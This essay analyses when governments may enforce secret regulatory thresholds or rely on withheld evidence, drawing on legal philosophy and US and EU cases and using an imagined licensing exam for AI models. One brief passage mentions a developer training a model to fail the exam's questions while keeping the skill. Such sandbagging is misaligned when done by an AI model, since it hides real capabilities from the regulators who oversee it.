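# Secret standards and non-public evidence in regulation: when may a government enforce a rule whose threshold it withholds?

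## Which parts of a rule can be kept secret

A secret standard is a requirement that officials enforce without publishing it, or without publishing the part that determines who it applies to. Non-public evidence is material that officials rely on in a decision but do not let the affected party inspect. Governments use both mainly in security matters. A well-known American example is the No-Fly List, which bars the people on it from flying in US airspace. Manes (2018) recounts in *Secret Law* that the government set up an agency within the FBI in 2003 to run a very large terrorist watch list. Narrower lists, including the No-Fly List, grew out of it, and for years the government tried to keep secret the criteria for adding people to these lists or removing them.

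Legal scholars call such rules secret law. Dakota Rudesill, in a definition that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has quoted, applies the term to legal authority that requires compliance although the government has classified it or otherwise kept it from the public. Manes counts a text as law if it lays down general rules that officials treat as binding on themselves, whether its title is "opinion", "manual" or "memorandum", but not if it only orders one particular action. For Manes, the law is secret if the general public cannot get it officially, even if Congress, the courts or a company's security-cleared lawyers have read it. On this view, a number in an agency's internal manual can be secret law if officials decide cases by it.

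### Five things an agency can withhold

When police post a speed limit but hide the camera that enforces it, drivers know the rule and the limit but not where their speed will be measured. Few people would call that secret law. If the sign instead read "do not drive too fast" and the police kept the limit to themselves, the rule would be public but its threshold, the value at which the penalty applies, would be withheld. A withheld threshold differs from a vague standard, for which officials have not settled on a figure and so have none to disclose. Manes notes that some of what critics call secret law may be vagueness of this kind.

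Many real roads have a milder version, in which the sign gives one number and the police stop only drivers who exceed it by an unannounced margin. The posted limit is a conduct rule, which tells the public how to act, while the police follow a decision rule, which tells officials how to decide. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen drew this distinction in 1984. The hidden margin does drivers no harm, since anyone who obeys the sign won't be stopped for speeding. The watch-list criteria were also a decision rule, but travellers had no public rule they could obey to be sure of boarding.

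The government withheld the rule itself in the case of the No-Fly List. Manes uses a comparison from criminal law to show that this goes much further than withholding the facts of a case. People accept that a judge may issue a search warrant under seal, but they would not accept a secret law governing searches, because nobody could then tell a lawful search from an unlawful one.

The test is the procedure for checking whether someone has reached the threshold. Examiners routinely publish the pass mark but keep the questions secret. The reverse also happens, as when a loan applicant knows her exact credit score but not the score the bank requires.

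Evidence concerns the facts of an individual case. A tax inspector may act on an informant's tip without telling the taxpayer who accused him or of what, but the tax code the inspector applies is published. Reasons explain how the evidence led to the result. An applicant refused a visa by form letter may know the visa rules and have supplied all the documents herself, and still not know why she was refused. Agencies ordinarily give public reasons when they make rules, and judges give them in their opinions, so that the people affected and higher courts can assess their work. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), a Yale Law Journal article, examines what happens when a government cannot reveal its reasons, as with many classified security decisions.

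### An invented example: the exam and the number T

An imaginary regulator tests every new AI model with 100 questions about attacking computer networks. If a model answers T or more correctly, its developer needs a licence before releasing it. If T is 70, a developer can release a model that scores 69 without a licence, but needs one for a model that scores 70. The regulator can choose whether to publish or keep secret each part of the scheme, including T.

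| What the regulator withholds | In the exam example | What the developer then lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Models that reach T need a licence | Any warning that the exam has consequences |
| Threshold | The value of T | Knowledge of where the line lies |
| Test | The questions and the marking scheme | A means of measuring its own model |
| Evidence | One model's answers and marks | A means of finding mistakes in its own case |
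| Reasons | Why the regulator concluded that this model reached T | An argument to answer |

A developer's ability to predict whether it needs a licence depends on whether T, the questions, or both are secret. If both are public, the developer can run the exam itself and will know before launch whether it needs a licence. If only the questions are secret, it can write a practice exam and estimate its result. If only T is secret, it can find out its exact score but not whether that score means it needs a licence. If both are secret, it learns the outcome when the regulator announces it.

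A developer that wants to cheat could also use this kind of knowledge to train the model to get exam questions wrong while keeping the underlying skill. This is gaming, which means changing what the regulator measures without changing what the rule is meant to control. Whether a secret T would prevent it depends on how well the developer can guess T and how severe the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

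### When a rule is coercive

A secret standard is more troubling when officials can use it to stop people from acting or punish them for it than when judges use it to award a poetry prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives the state's enforcement of law, by direct force or punishment, as one of the clearest cases of coercion. Turning a passenger back at the gate is direct coercion, and legally barring a developer from releasing its model is close to it.

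Robert Nozick's 1969 account of coercion, which shaped most later work, focuses on threats and leaves out direct force. Roughly, P coerces Q out of doing something when P aims to prevent it and credibly tells Q that he will make doing it less attractive to Q than refraining, and Q refrains partly for that reason. This requires a way to tell threats from offers, since both take the form "if you do this, I will do that." The usual answer is that refusing a threat leaves Q worse off than a baseline, the position he would otherwise be in, while refusing an offer does not. A regulator makes an offer by promising to buy a company's product if the company sits the exam, and a threat by hinting that the company's unrelated export licences will be delayed if it doesn't.

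Baselines can conflict, though. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but plainly a threat compared with what ought to happen. Regulation can produce a milder form of the same conflict. Suppose an agency usually takes a year to answer applications, though the law entitles applicants to an answer in three months. If it then promises prompt answers to any firm that joins a "voluntary" programme, it is offering the firm only what it already owed.

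Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard treatment, adopts the moral baseline and adds that a threat coerces only if it leaves the other party no reasonable choice but to give in. On this account, coercion looks wrongful by definition, which makes it hard to describe ordinary law enforcement as coercion at all. A more neutral definition is better for judging regulation. A rule is coercive if officials can block what a party wants to do, or can make the consequences of refusal so severe that compliance is the only reasonable course. Whether the coercion is justified is a separate question.

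American courts have considered when official encouragement crosses this line mostly in free-speech disputes. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York department that regulates insurers. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's of London that her department would be less interested in pursuing certain unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that these allegations, which they had to take as true at that stage, described unconstitutional coercion. They considered the official's authority, what she communicated and how the regulated company reacted. They did not need to settle the philosophers' question about baselines, because they found that Lloyd's could reasonably have understood the message as coercive whether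 it was called a threat or an inducement.

The Court relied on an older case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, about a state commission that blacklisted publications. The commission had no power to impose formal penalties, but the Court found that compliance with its directives "was not voluntary". Both cases rest on the First Amendment's protection of speech, so neither provides a rule that can be applied directly to areas such as product testing. But the three factors the justices considered are sensible ones to consider for any scheme called voluntary. Future regulation can also be the threat, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes in discussing "jawboning", the practice of informally pressing companies to regulate themselves. This is why Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, could use the language of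 licensing for a framework that President Trump had ordered as voluntary.

### Classified, or simply unpublished

Officials classify information when they judge that its release could damage national security. After that, only people with a clearance and a need to see it may read it, and anyone who leaks it risks punishment. Governments also keep much unclassified information from the public simply by not releasing it.

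Both kinds can exist in a single scheme. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. It does not label the accompanying voluntary framework classified, but the White House withheld the framework anyway. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

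Whether a threshold is classified or merely unpublished affects what a company can reasonably ask for. If the imaginary regulator has classified T, a developer's lawyer may need a clearance to hear the number and cannot repeat it to the engineers who would use it. If the regulator has merely not published T, an official can read it out over the telephone, and the same official could decide to publish it tomorrow. A claim of harm to national security supports classifying T, at least if the claim is true. If nobody thought T dangerous enough to classify, the agency needs another ground for withholding it, such as the risk that companies would game the rule or the need to protect a company's trade secrets.

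### Shallow and deep secrets

It also matters whether people know that something is being withheld. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished between shallow and deep secrets in private dealings. An employee faces a shallow secret if she knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance but not what anyone said, and a deep one if she has no idea that there was a meeting. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) applied the distinction to government. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret when the public knows that an agency is holding them back, and a deep one when nobody outside suspects that any such evidence exists.

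The practical difference is that the target of a shallow secret can do something about it. A developer that knows a threshold T exists can ask for the number, lobby for its release or go to court. But if the regulator has examined a developer's model in secret and the developer's paperwork then stalls without explanation, the developer does not know what to ask for.

Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sorts of people matter because ten intelligence officers from one agency share training and an outlook. Adding a few Justice Department lawyers may change the policy, because their job is to object to illegality. Timing matters because disclosure after the decision gives outsiders no chance to influence it. So a regulator that publishes its threshold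 a month after blocking a model has kept a deeper secret than one that tells Congress beforehand that a threshold is coming, even if the first ends up disclosing more.

How deep a secret looks depends partly on how one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was devising secret ways to fight, but hardly anyone imagined radiation experiments on human beings. Similarly, the public may know that a regulator "tests AI models for safety" without suspecting that a test score can keep a product off the market. Pozen points out that the rules for classifying documents are themselves public, which makes a secret shallower because citizens at least know how it came about.

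Pozen doubts that secret laws are often very deep, because the people who enforce them have to know them. Coercive thresholds should be shallower still, since anyone officials stop will generally notice. But a shallow secret is not necessarily a decent one. Pozen's extreme case is Stalin's Soviet Union, where everyone knew that certain acts could lead to a labour camp, but no code listed them. The authorities wanted people to know enough to be afraid, and kept the list unofficial so that nobody could scrutinize it.

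### Rulemaking, individual decisions and the courts

The Administrative Procedure Act is the central statute of US administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers. An agency normally sets a general standard by rulemaking. It publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and then issues the final rule with an explanation. When an agency applies a standard to one party, by granting or refusing a licence, this is called adjudication, even if no judge or hearing is involved.

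The record is the material the agency had before it when it made its decision. A court uses it in judicial review to check whether the agency had the power to act, followed the required procedure and reached a reasonable decision. The court ordinarily relies on the record and the reasons the agency gave at the time, and does not let the agency's lawyers offer better reasons later.

In the exam example, choosing T is rulemaking, while finding that one model scored 74 and needs a licence is an individual decision. The record of that decision would include the questions, the model's answers and the marks, and both a developer challenging the decision and the judge will want to see all of it. However, the Act has an exception that lets agencies make many national security rules without public notice and comment, and Manes cites research finding that the exception also shields most such rules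 from meaningful court review.

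## Why coercive rules are expected to be public, and the case for exceptions

In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas made publication part of his definition of law. Jeremy Bentham later complained that English judges made law the way a man trains a dog, by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it. Modern philosophers usually discuss publicity as one part of the rule of law, the ideal that governments should use their power through rules that people can know and follow. Celano's *Publicity and the Rule of Law* lists two kinds of requirements for the rule of law. Laws should be public, clear, stable, consistent, possible to obey and not retrospective. The institutions that apply them should be impartial and hear both sides.

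The main arguments for publicity do not count equally against every kind of secret, because withholding a threshold breaches a requirement about laws and withholding evidence breaches a requirement about institutions.

### King Rex and the need for guidance

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller used a fable in *The Morality of Law* (1964) to explain why rules should be public. A well-meaning king called Rex abolishes his country's old laws and fails in eight ways to replace them. At first he decides each dispute as it comes, but nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code and announces that he will decide cases by it, but he has so little confidence in it that he keeps its contents a state secret. His subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot learn. Rex's later rules are retrospective, obscure, contradictory, impossible to obey or constantly changing. Finally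 he produces a good code but ignores it in his judgments.

Rex's secret code was a decision rule without a corresponding conduct rule. His subjects were hardly better off when he decided cases by the code instead of by whim, because they could neither follow the code nor check that he was following it.

Fuller described law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules", and thought that a ruler who failed completely in any of the eight ways had no legal system. Joseph Raz drew a more modest conclusion in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977). He compared meeting the requirements of the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. Sharpness makes a knife better at cutting, but a murderer can use a sharp knife, and an unjust regime can publish very clear laws. On this view publicity has what Celano calls instrumental value, because people cannot follow an instruction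 they have not been given.

The argument counts most heavily against a secret threshold. In the earlier example of the exam for AI models, a developer that wants to stay below T cannot do so without knowing T. Keeping the questions secret does much less harm if the regulator describes the skills it is testing, just as students can prepare for a geography exam without seeing the paper. But if an exam on "attacking computer networks" gave half its marks for writing persuasive emails, the description would mislead developers, and the secret test would have the effect of a secret rule. The argument counts least against withholding evidence about one model, because that evidence is usually produced after the developer has made the choices the rule was meant to guide.

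The regulator can reply that it doesn't want developers to base their decisions on T. Suppose it publicly orders them to submit every new model and wait for an answer. Any developer can obey that order without knowing T, which determines only what the officials do next. If guiding developers were the only reason to make rules public, the officials could keep T secret.

### Planning around official force

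The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government should fix and announce its rules in advance, so that people can foresee fairly reliably how officials will use force and plan their lives accordingly. He compared such rules to signposts, which help travellers without telling them which road to take. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he added that people need never be coerced if they know beforehand which actions will bring coercion and can avoid them.

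A developer under the "submit and wait" order can obey perfectly and still spend a year building a model without knowing whether it will be allowed to sell it. Because T is secret, the developer can't tell how far a model is from the threshold. If T were publicly 70 and only the questions were secret, it could at least plan with a margin. If its practice exam usually comes within five points of the official result, a model that scores 60 in practice is fairly safe and one that scores 68 is not.

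Raz thought that respecting people's dignity includes treating them as capable of planning their own futures, and that a government that encourages expectations and then frustrates them does something close to entrapment. Celano draws out the principle that, other things being equal, it is unjust to blame and punish someone for breaking a norm that he did not know and, through no fault of his own, could not have found out. This principle supports a developer that asked for T and was refused, but not one that never opened the published rulebook.

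Celano limits the publicity principle to norms that exist only because somebody laid them down. People can work out for themselves that murder is wrong, but they have to be told that a threshold is 70.

How strongly this counts against a withheld threshold depends on how officials use the threshold. If the regulator fines a developer for releasing a model that scored 74, and the developer could not have known that 74 was over the line, the fine is plainly unjust. If the regulator announces before release that the model needs a licence, it disrupts the developer's plans but does not blame the developer for anything. Hayek would still have objected to requiring a licence in this way, but the principle about punishment gives no reason to object.

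The regulator might try to meet these complaints by writing to each developer in confidence to say what T is. Celano imagines a regime of this kind, which sends each of its subjects the law in a sealed envelope. Everybody under this regime knows the law, but he expects most people to deny that the law is public. He concludes that publicity requires common knowledge, or a workable approximation to it. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the law, knows that everyone else knows it, knows that everyone else knows that too, and so on.

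Disclosing a rule only to those it binds causes practical problems. Many people obey a rule partly because they expect others to obey it, as with taxes. A developer that holds back a profitable model because of a confidential threshold of 70 wants to be sure that its rivals were given the same number. People also plan around how officials will treat others. A hospital that might build its records system on a particular model needs to know whether the regulator may soon stop that model, but it can't see the confidential letter sent to the developer.

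### Being able to answer

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has complained that writers in Fuller's tradition attend too much to the form of rules and too little to what happens at a hearing. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), he emphasised that before officials penalise people, they owe them, among other things, an impartial tribunal, a chance to see and challenge the evidence and to argue about the meaning of the law, and reasons for the result. Deciding what to do about a person, he wrote, differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house, because the person has a point of view that the tribunal must take into account.

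On this argument, secret evidence is the most serious problem. Suppose a developer knows that T is 70 and that its model scored 74, but isn't allowed to see the answers or the marks. If the examiner added up the marks wrongly, confused the model with another, or mistook a harmless answer for an attack, the developer could not show it.

A developer in the opposite position, who has the marked paper but doesn't know T, can correct the mistakes but can't tell whether the corrections will be enough. Lowering the score from 74 to 71 frees the model if T is 72 but not if T is 70. The developer also can't argue that the regulator had no legal power to set T where it did.

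Secret questions can be a smaller obstacle, because the regulator can hide them before the exam and show them to the developer in a later dispute. The regulator loses little by showing them if it writes new questions for the next model. This late disclosure gives a party much of what Waldron asks for but almost nothing of what Hayek asks for, because a defendant who receives a copy of a secret code on the first morning of his trial can argue about what it means but can no longer obey it.

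### Obedience and open criticism

In an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. He had in mind plans that would fail once announced because everyone would resist them, and he thought only injustice could provoke such universal resistance. He recognised that passing this test does not show that a plan is just, since a ruler powerful enough to ignore resistance can announce an unjust plan without endangering it.

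The result of Kant's test depends on which principle the officials are following. A regulator can openly declare that it will stop models that score above an undisclosed number, but not that it will call a model dangerous whenever its developer has annoyed the minister. The test is harder to apply to the number itself. Announcing the threshold T might ruin the scheme because developers would game the exam, even if they all thought 70 was a fair threshold. Surprise inspections need secrecy for the same innocent reason. But officials might also withhold T because it is absurdly low and they expect an outcry, and then Kant's objection applies in full. An outside developer cannot tell which reason they have.

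The philosopher Christopher Kutz makes a related argument in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009). MacIntosh (2018), in *Logically Private Laws*, reports that Kutz distinguishes direct secrecy from meta-secrecy, much as Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. Kutz holds that a state that hides the existence of its secrets in effect accepts no limits on its power and so loses its legitimacy. He also worries that secret law impairs citizens' understanding of themselves, because laws represent the people in whose name a government makes them, and those people cannot tell what they stand for if they cannot read the laws.

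A government can hardly be obliged to make every citizen know every law. Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, argues against Kutz that law which is merely obscure is neither secret nor necessarily a problem. No state can gather its people in a gymnasium and read out the criminal code, to use an image from *Access, Promulgation, and Propaganda*. Celano accepts the point and requires only that citizens know roughly how the state makes law and that it publishes the results, and that anyone be able to consult a reliable official record, with a lawyer's help if necessary. A threshold published in an annex that few people read meets this standard, but one withheld from the public does not, even if many officials know it, because in Celano's view the rule of law concerns the law's relationship to ordinary people.

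He adds that free and equal citizens have a right to criticise the rules that bind them, and they can only criticise rules they know. This again makes the threshold the worst thing to withhold. A lower T keeps more dangerous models off the market but also more harmless ones, and how many harmless models to block in order to stop dangerous ones is a political question. Voters cannot debate whether 70 is too low if they have never seen the number. Keeping the exam questions secret mainly shuts out specialists, who could otherwise judge whether the exam measures anything useful. The marked paper of a single model matters less to the public, although many such papers together would show how the regulator behaves.

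### A secret number compared with a vague word

A fully published rule can also leave people guessing. Suppose one regulator announces that "dangerously capable" models need a licence and decides each case on its merits, while another fixes the threshold T at 70 and keeps it secret. Developers cannot predict the result in borderline cases under either regime.

The secret number limits officials' discretion more than the vague phrase does. Every model that scores 69 is exempt, whoever made it, and a judge or legislator with access to the number can check this. Under the vague phrase, officials can treat two models with the same score differently and defend both decisions.

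Outsiders, though, can do more with the vague phrase than with a secret threshold. A developer can argue that a model which only explains well-known attacks is not dangerous. Its lawyers can compare earlier decisions, and its critics can argue that "dangerously" should cover more than it does. Waldron has defended open-ended standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, arguing that they guide people by requiring them to use their judgement. Judgement can help people assess whether a speed is reasonable, but they cannot use it to work out whether a regulator has chosen a threshold of 70 or 65.

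A secret number is better than a vague public standard only if someone outside the agency knows the number and checks the agency's decisions against it. Otherwise, developers are in the same position as Rex's subjects, who had only his word that there was a code. The vague standard is then better, because officials who apply it at least have to defend their reading of a text that everyone can see.

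### Dan-Cohen's two rooms

The arguments so far assume that the public should hear whatever officials hear. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) challenged that assumption for the criminal law. He started from Bentham's observation that telling people not to steal and telling a judge to hang convicted thieves are separate commands with separate audiences. Bentham thought the command to the judge still implied the command to the public, but Dan-Cohen denied that the two had to match.

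Dan-Cohen asked readers to imagine the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms. Lawmakers send conduct rules to the public and decision rules to the officials, and neither group can hear what the other is told. Under this condition, which he called acoustic separation, lawmakers could give the two groups different rules whenever that served their purposes better.

One of his examples is duress, the defence available to a person who commits a crime because someone has threatened him. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought the law should forbid crime most emphatically when the temptation is strongest. Supporters of the defence find it unfair to punish someone for yielding to pressure that the judge might have yielded to as well. Lawmakers ordinarily have to give up some deterrence or some compassion, but in the world of two rooms they can have both. The public hears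 only that theft is a crime, while judges hear that they should not punish people who stole under duress. Since the public doesn't know about the defence, nobody gives in to a threat more readily because he is counting on it.

In practice, the separation between officials and the public is incomplete. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) uses the term "acoustic leakage" for cases where ordinary citizens learn the decision rules. Dan-Cohen saw that even in his imaginary world, people might guess those rules from the pattern of results. But he thought that every society has some partial separation, because certain messages are more likely to reach officials than the public. He called the use of this gap selective transmission, and a legal practice can work this way without anybody having planned it.

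*On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law* (Singer, 1986) explains one of Dan-Cohen's examples, vague drafting. A legislature that wants to prevent one act passes a statute loose enough to seem to cover similar acts too. Cautious people avoid all of them, which Dan-Cohen called safe-siding. If someone does commit one of the similar acts, the courts read the statute narrowly and acquit him. A regulator could do the same by announcing a stern, loosely worded standard while privately allowing every model below 70. This would make developers somewhat more cautious without penalising any whose models fall below 70.

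This is a serious argument for keeping some decision rules secret. Dan-Cohen notes that when officials are more lenient than the public rule, as with the unannounced speeding margin, nobody is likely to complain that he expected punishment and did not receive it. People who stay well clear of the limit to be safe give up lawful and perhaps valuable activities, but officials do not trap anyone.

The argument does not extend to a secret threshold that is stricter than the public text, or to one that has no accompanying public rule. Suppose the published rule covers "dangerous" models, and a developer honestly and reasonably judges its model harmless. If the regulator applies a secret threshold T of 70 to the model's score of 74 and fines the developer, the developer fares worse than the published rule gave it reason to expect. It is therefore useful to check whether officials could use any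 secret decision rule to penalise a party that had carefully obeyed the public rules.

Singer rejected Dan-Cohen's account even as a description of American criminal law. Dan-Cohen had cited cases of prisoners who escape after threats of death or rape and then plead necessity. In *People v. Lovercamp*, a California court set five strict conditions for putting that plea to a jury, including that the prisoner surrender immediately after the escape. As Singer reconstructs the argument, Dan-Cohen took such cases to show that courts deny the defence to people who know about it in advance, as one would expect if it were meant only for judges to know about. Singer replied that some later courts had refused to apply the five conditions rigidly. He also argued that a court breaks the separation when it publishes a decision creating an exception. He thought the model looked more like a totalitarian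 state, and gave the example of the Soviet Union, where the offence of "parasitism" was vague enough to frighten people away from all sorts of conduct and some court decisions remained unpublished. He thought such a system would be unjust and would do more harm than good in the long run.

Singer read Dan-Cohen as a supporter of selective transmission, although Dan-Cohen repeatedly denied endorsing it. He concluded that selective transmission is compatible with the rule of law, but that this does not establish its legitimacy. He thought the compatibility only drew attention to moral dilemmas that law cannot escape. Celano considers even the compatibility debatable at best. If Dan-Cohen is right, an agency can cite him to answer the charge that its secret decision rule violates the rule of law, but it must still justify withholding the rule from the public.

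### Laws that work only if unknown

Fuller himself allowed an exception. According to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, he thought that a legislature funding research into a new weapon might have to keep the full details of the funding law secret, which he called a "grim necessity". His example is a spending law. It tells officials how they may spend money and does not require the public to change their behaviour, so people lose no guidance by not seeing the details.

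MacIntosh goes much further, describing "logically private laws" whose existence, legitimacy, goodness and effectiveness all depend on their not being widely known. If the public learned of such a law, voters would mistakenly repeal it, or the people it was aimed at would evade it. In one of his examples, countries whose populations still hate each other make a secret treaty. Their leaders go on insulting each other in public, while the citizens enjoy a peace they would have rejected. He would also allow secret laws in a war between groups whose interests cannot be reconciled.

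An obvious objection to secret laws is that people deserve fair warning. MacIntosh answers that some laws exist not to deter anyone but to authorise officials to stop people who would act regardless, and that a warning would only help those people succeed. A terrorist already knows that killing is illegal, so he does not need to know the rules on police surveillance to know that his plan is wrong. MacIntosh also thinks people can work out good laws by asking what the law ought to be. He says he has always been law-abiding but could not recite a single law of his country, and he doubts his readers could state the exact rule on jaywalking.

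This reply is persuasive for a law against murder but weak for a numerical threshold. MacIntosh concedes that people can infer the spirit of a law in this way but not its exact letter, and a threshold is all letter. A sensible developer could guess that a regulator would worry about models that attack networks, but not whether the worry begins at a score of 65 or 70. On Celano's account, somebody has to communicate that sort of fact.

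Another objection is that a law must be against voters' will if they would repeal it once they knew of it. MacIntosh replies with the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. Ulysses begged to be released while the song lasted, but staying tied still served the aim he had thought through beforehand. MacIntosh suggests that citizens who want security above all may likewise sensibly let their leaders hide measures that the public would lose the nerve to continue.

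The comparison leaves out how much Ulysses knew. He chose the ropes himself, for one voyage, and could see them. In place of that choice, MacIntosh points out that Americans live under a constitution that arguably allows the president to do whatever he judges necessary for defence, but MacIntosh admits that he isn't sure how sweeping such an authorisation can be. A public vote in the legislature to let an agency set a secret threshold, for a stated purpose and a limited time, would be a much closer parallel, because voters would know that the threshold existed, though not what it was.

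Critics also fear abuse. The writer Julian Sanchez objected that a president can keep consulting government lawyers until one approves his plan, and the philosopher Claire Finkelstein worried that an executive which reviews its own orders is under no real constraint. MacIntosh thinks both underestimate the outside checks. Government lawyers would probably refuse to approve a plan that had nothing to do with defence, and judges, congressional committees and the president's successor can look at the order later. He similarly replies to Kutz that a state can keep the existence of a law secret and still accept limits on its power, if other branches of government oversee it.

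MacIntosh is right that secrecy is not the same as unlimited power. But overseers often act because somebody complains, and people cannot complain if they do not know that a secret law has harmed them. The overseers then have to find the problem themselves. MacIntosh grants that checks may come too late, but he blames the need for haste, which also affects open government. When a government makes a mistake openly, however, people usually criticize it within days.

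Even MacIntosh holds that leaders have a duty to review secret laws periodically and ask whether good reasons for them remain, because threats fade and governments discover that they overreacted.

His strongest cases involve officials acting against people who intend to break a public law anyway. A licensing threshold applies mainly to businesses that would comply if they knew what it was. A government that withholds it from them needs a different defence, that enough of them would use the number to cheat, and whether they would is an empirical question.

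## Checking whether the law allows an unpublished standard

A government that wants to withhold a threshold needs legal permission as well as a good reason. Manes describes the US law on this as a patchwork of constitutional clauses, statutes and court doctrines, which he calls the law of secret law, and the European systems are hardly simpler. The main questions are whether officials must publish the standard, what happens if they don't, whether the affected party could have known what the standard required anyway, and whether a statute authorises the secrecy. Some answers may favour the government and others the affected party. For example, an agency may be free to keep a number out of the official journal and still be unable to fine anyone for exceeding it.

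### Must officials publish the standard?

Before 1935 the United States had no central place for publishing agency rules, and officials often did not know which ones were in force. Manes mentions two cases in which government lawyers reached the Supreme Court before discovering that the regulation at issue had changed or disappeared. Congress responded with the Federal Register Act, which created an official journal where presidents had to publish their proclamations and executive orders of "general applicability and legal effect".

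This duty is limited in two ways. The Act lets the president decide which documents meet that description, and firmly requires publication only of those that prescribe a penalty. It also mentions only proclamations and executive orders, so a president can avoid publishing an order by calling it a Presidential Policy Directive or a National Security Presidential Memorandum. The Justice Department holds that such directives have the same legal force as executive orders. George W. Bush's administration used secret directives to revoke or modify published orders, and for years neither Congress nor the public knew that the published text was out of date.

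The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 places stricter requirements on agencies. It lets anyone request government records, but it also requires agencies to disclose some material without a request. They must publish in the Federal Register their substantive rules of general applicability and their general statements of policy and interpretation. They must also make available other documents that guide their decisions, including staff manuals and instructions that affect members of the public. In the earlier example of the exam for AI models, the threshold T decides which developers need a licence, so it looks like a substantive rule of general applicability. The regulator could not avoid the Act by putting T only in a manual for its examiners, because the Act covers such manuals too.

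But FOIA's nine exemptions limit these duties to publish as well as the right to request records. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. FOIA therefore does not require an agency to publish T if it is properly classified, but if officials have merely not released T, the duty to publish applies unless another exemption covers it. FOIA also does not cover the president, his close advisers or the National Security Council, although Manes notes that a presidential directive may come within the Act once an agency holds a copy.

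European Union law is much stricter. The EU treaties require the institutions to publish every regulation in the Official Journal, and a regulation cannot take effect before it is published.

### What happens if they don't?

Under the US Code (2012), if the law required an agency to publish a rule and it did not, the rule cannot adversely affect a person who lacked "actual and timely notice of the terms". A developer that has only heard of a withheld threshold does not know its terms, because the number is the only term that matters.

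Parties can lose this protection fairly easily. According to FindLaw's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (1998), courts will not invalidate an agency's action if the party had actual notice, if the failure to publish did not harm it, or if it cannot show that it could have taken "an alternative course of conduct". A developer that would have submitted the same model anyway may therefore have no claim. Showing an alternative can also be awkward. Suppose the regulator unlawfully leaves T unpublished and then blocks a model that scored 74. If the developer argues that it would have trained the model to score 69, the regulator will reply that it kept T secret to prevent that. The developer has a better argument if it would have left out the hacking skills altogether or built a different product.

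The answer was blunter in a European case about tennis racquets. In September 2005, security officials at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because they regarded the racquets he was carrying as prohibited articles. He boarded with them anyway and had to leave the plane. A published regulation gave examples of prohibited articles, including "baseball clubs or similar instruments", but the European Commission had put more detailed measures in the annex to a later regulation and ordered the annex kept secret. The Austrian tribunal that heard Heinrich's complaint thought passengers could not comply with an annex they could not read.

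The European Court of Justice agreed in *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009). It held that the annex had no binding force so far as it was meant to impose obligations on individuals, because people must be able to ascertain "unequivocally" what their rights and obligations are. It made no difference whether the annex imposed obligations on passengers directly or required national governments to impose them, because passengers need the European text to check whether a national rule follows it.

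According to a press release from the European Court of Justice (2008), the Court's adviser, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, considered the "persistent and deliberate" failure to publish so grave that the Court should declare the regulation non-existent. The judges did not strike it down, and governments still had to keep dangerous objects off aircraft. The judges also did not decide whether the duty to publish regulations can ever have exceptions. But they refused three governments' request to keep the secret measures in force until the Commission could replace them.

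John Gilmore did worse in California on similar facts. On 4 July 2002 he tried to fly to Washington without showing identification, first from Oakland and then from San Francisco. One airline clerk guessed that identification was a federal aviation requirement, and a supervisor called it airline policy. A security officer then told him that the rule was in government Security Directives, which could change weekly, were given to airlines orally and could not be shown to passengers. The government had designated the directive "sensitive security information", meaning that officials think its release would endanger transport. Gilmore could have flown without identification if he had accepted a more thorough search, but he refused.

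In *John Gilmore v. Alberto R. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the government to file the directive under seal and read it without showing it to Gilmore. The judges rejected his claim that the secret rule violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They reasoned that nobody faced prosecution under the policy, which only kept him off commercial flights. He also had actual notice, because he had learned what to do from airline staff and a sign at the ticket counter. The judges added that the directive gave airline staff clear standards and applied to every passenger, so it did not invite arbitrary treatment. The digital-rights group EFF and several library associations urged the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that Congress never meant agencies to have unchecked power to regulate the public by secret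 rules, but the Court declined.

Heinrich had about as much practical notice as Gilmore. Officials had told him that he could not take the racquets into the cabin, and he could presumably have put them in the hold. The European judges did not ask what he knew, because under the treaty a regulation has no legal effect until it appears in the Official Journal. The American judges were applying a constitutional guarantee of notice, which spoken instructions satisfied. Spoken notice suits a rule like "show identification", since a clerk can tell a passenger everything he needs to know to comply. It suits a threshold much less well, because a developer told only that its latest model needs a licence learns very little about whether its next one will.

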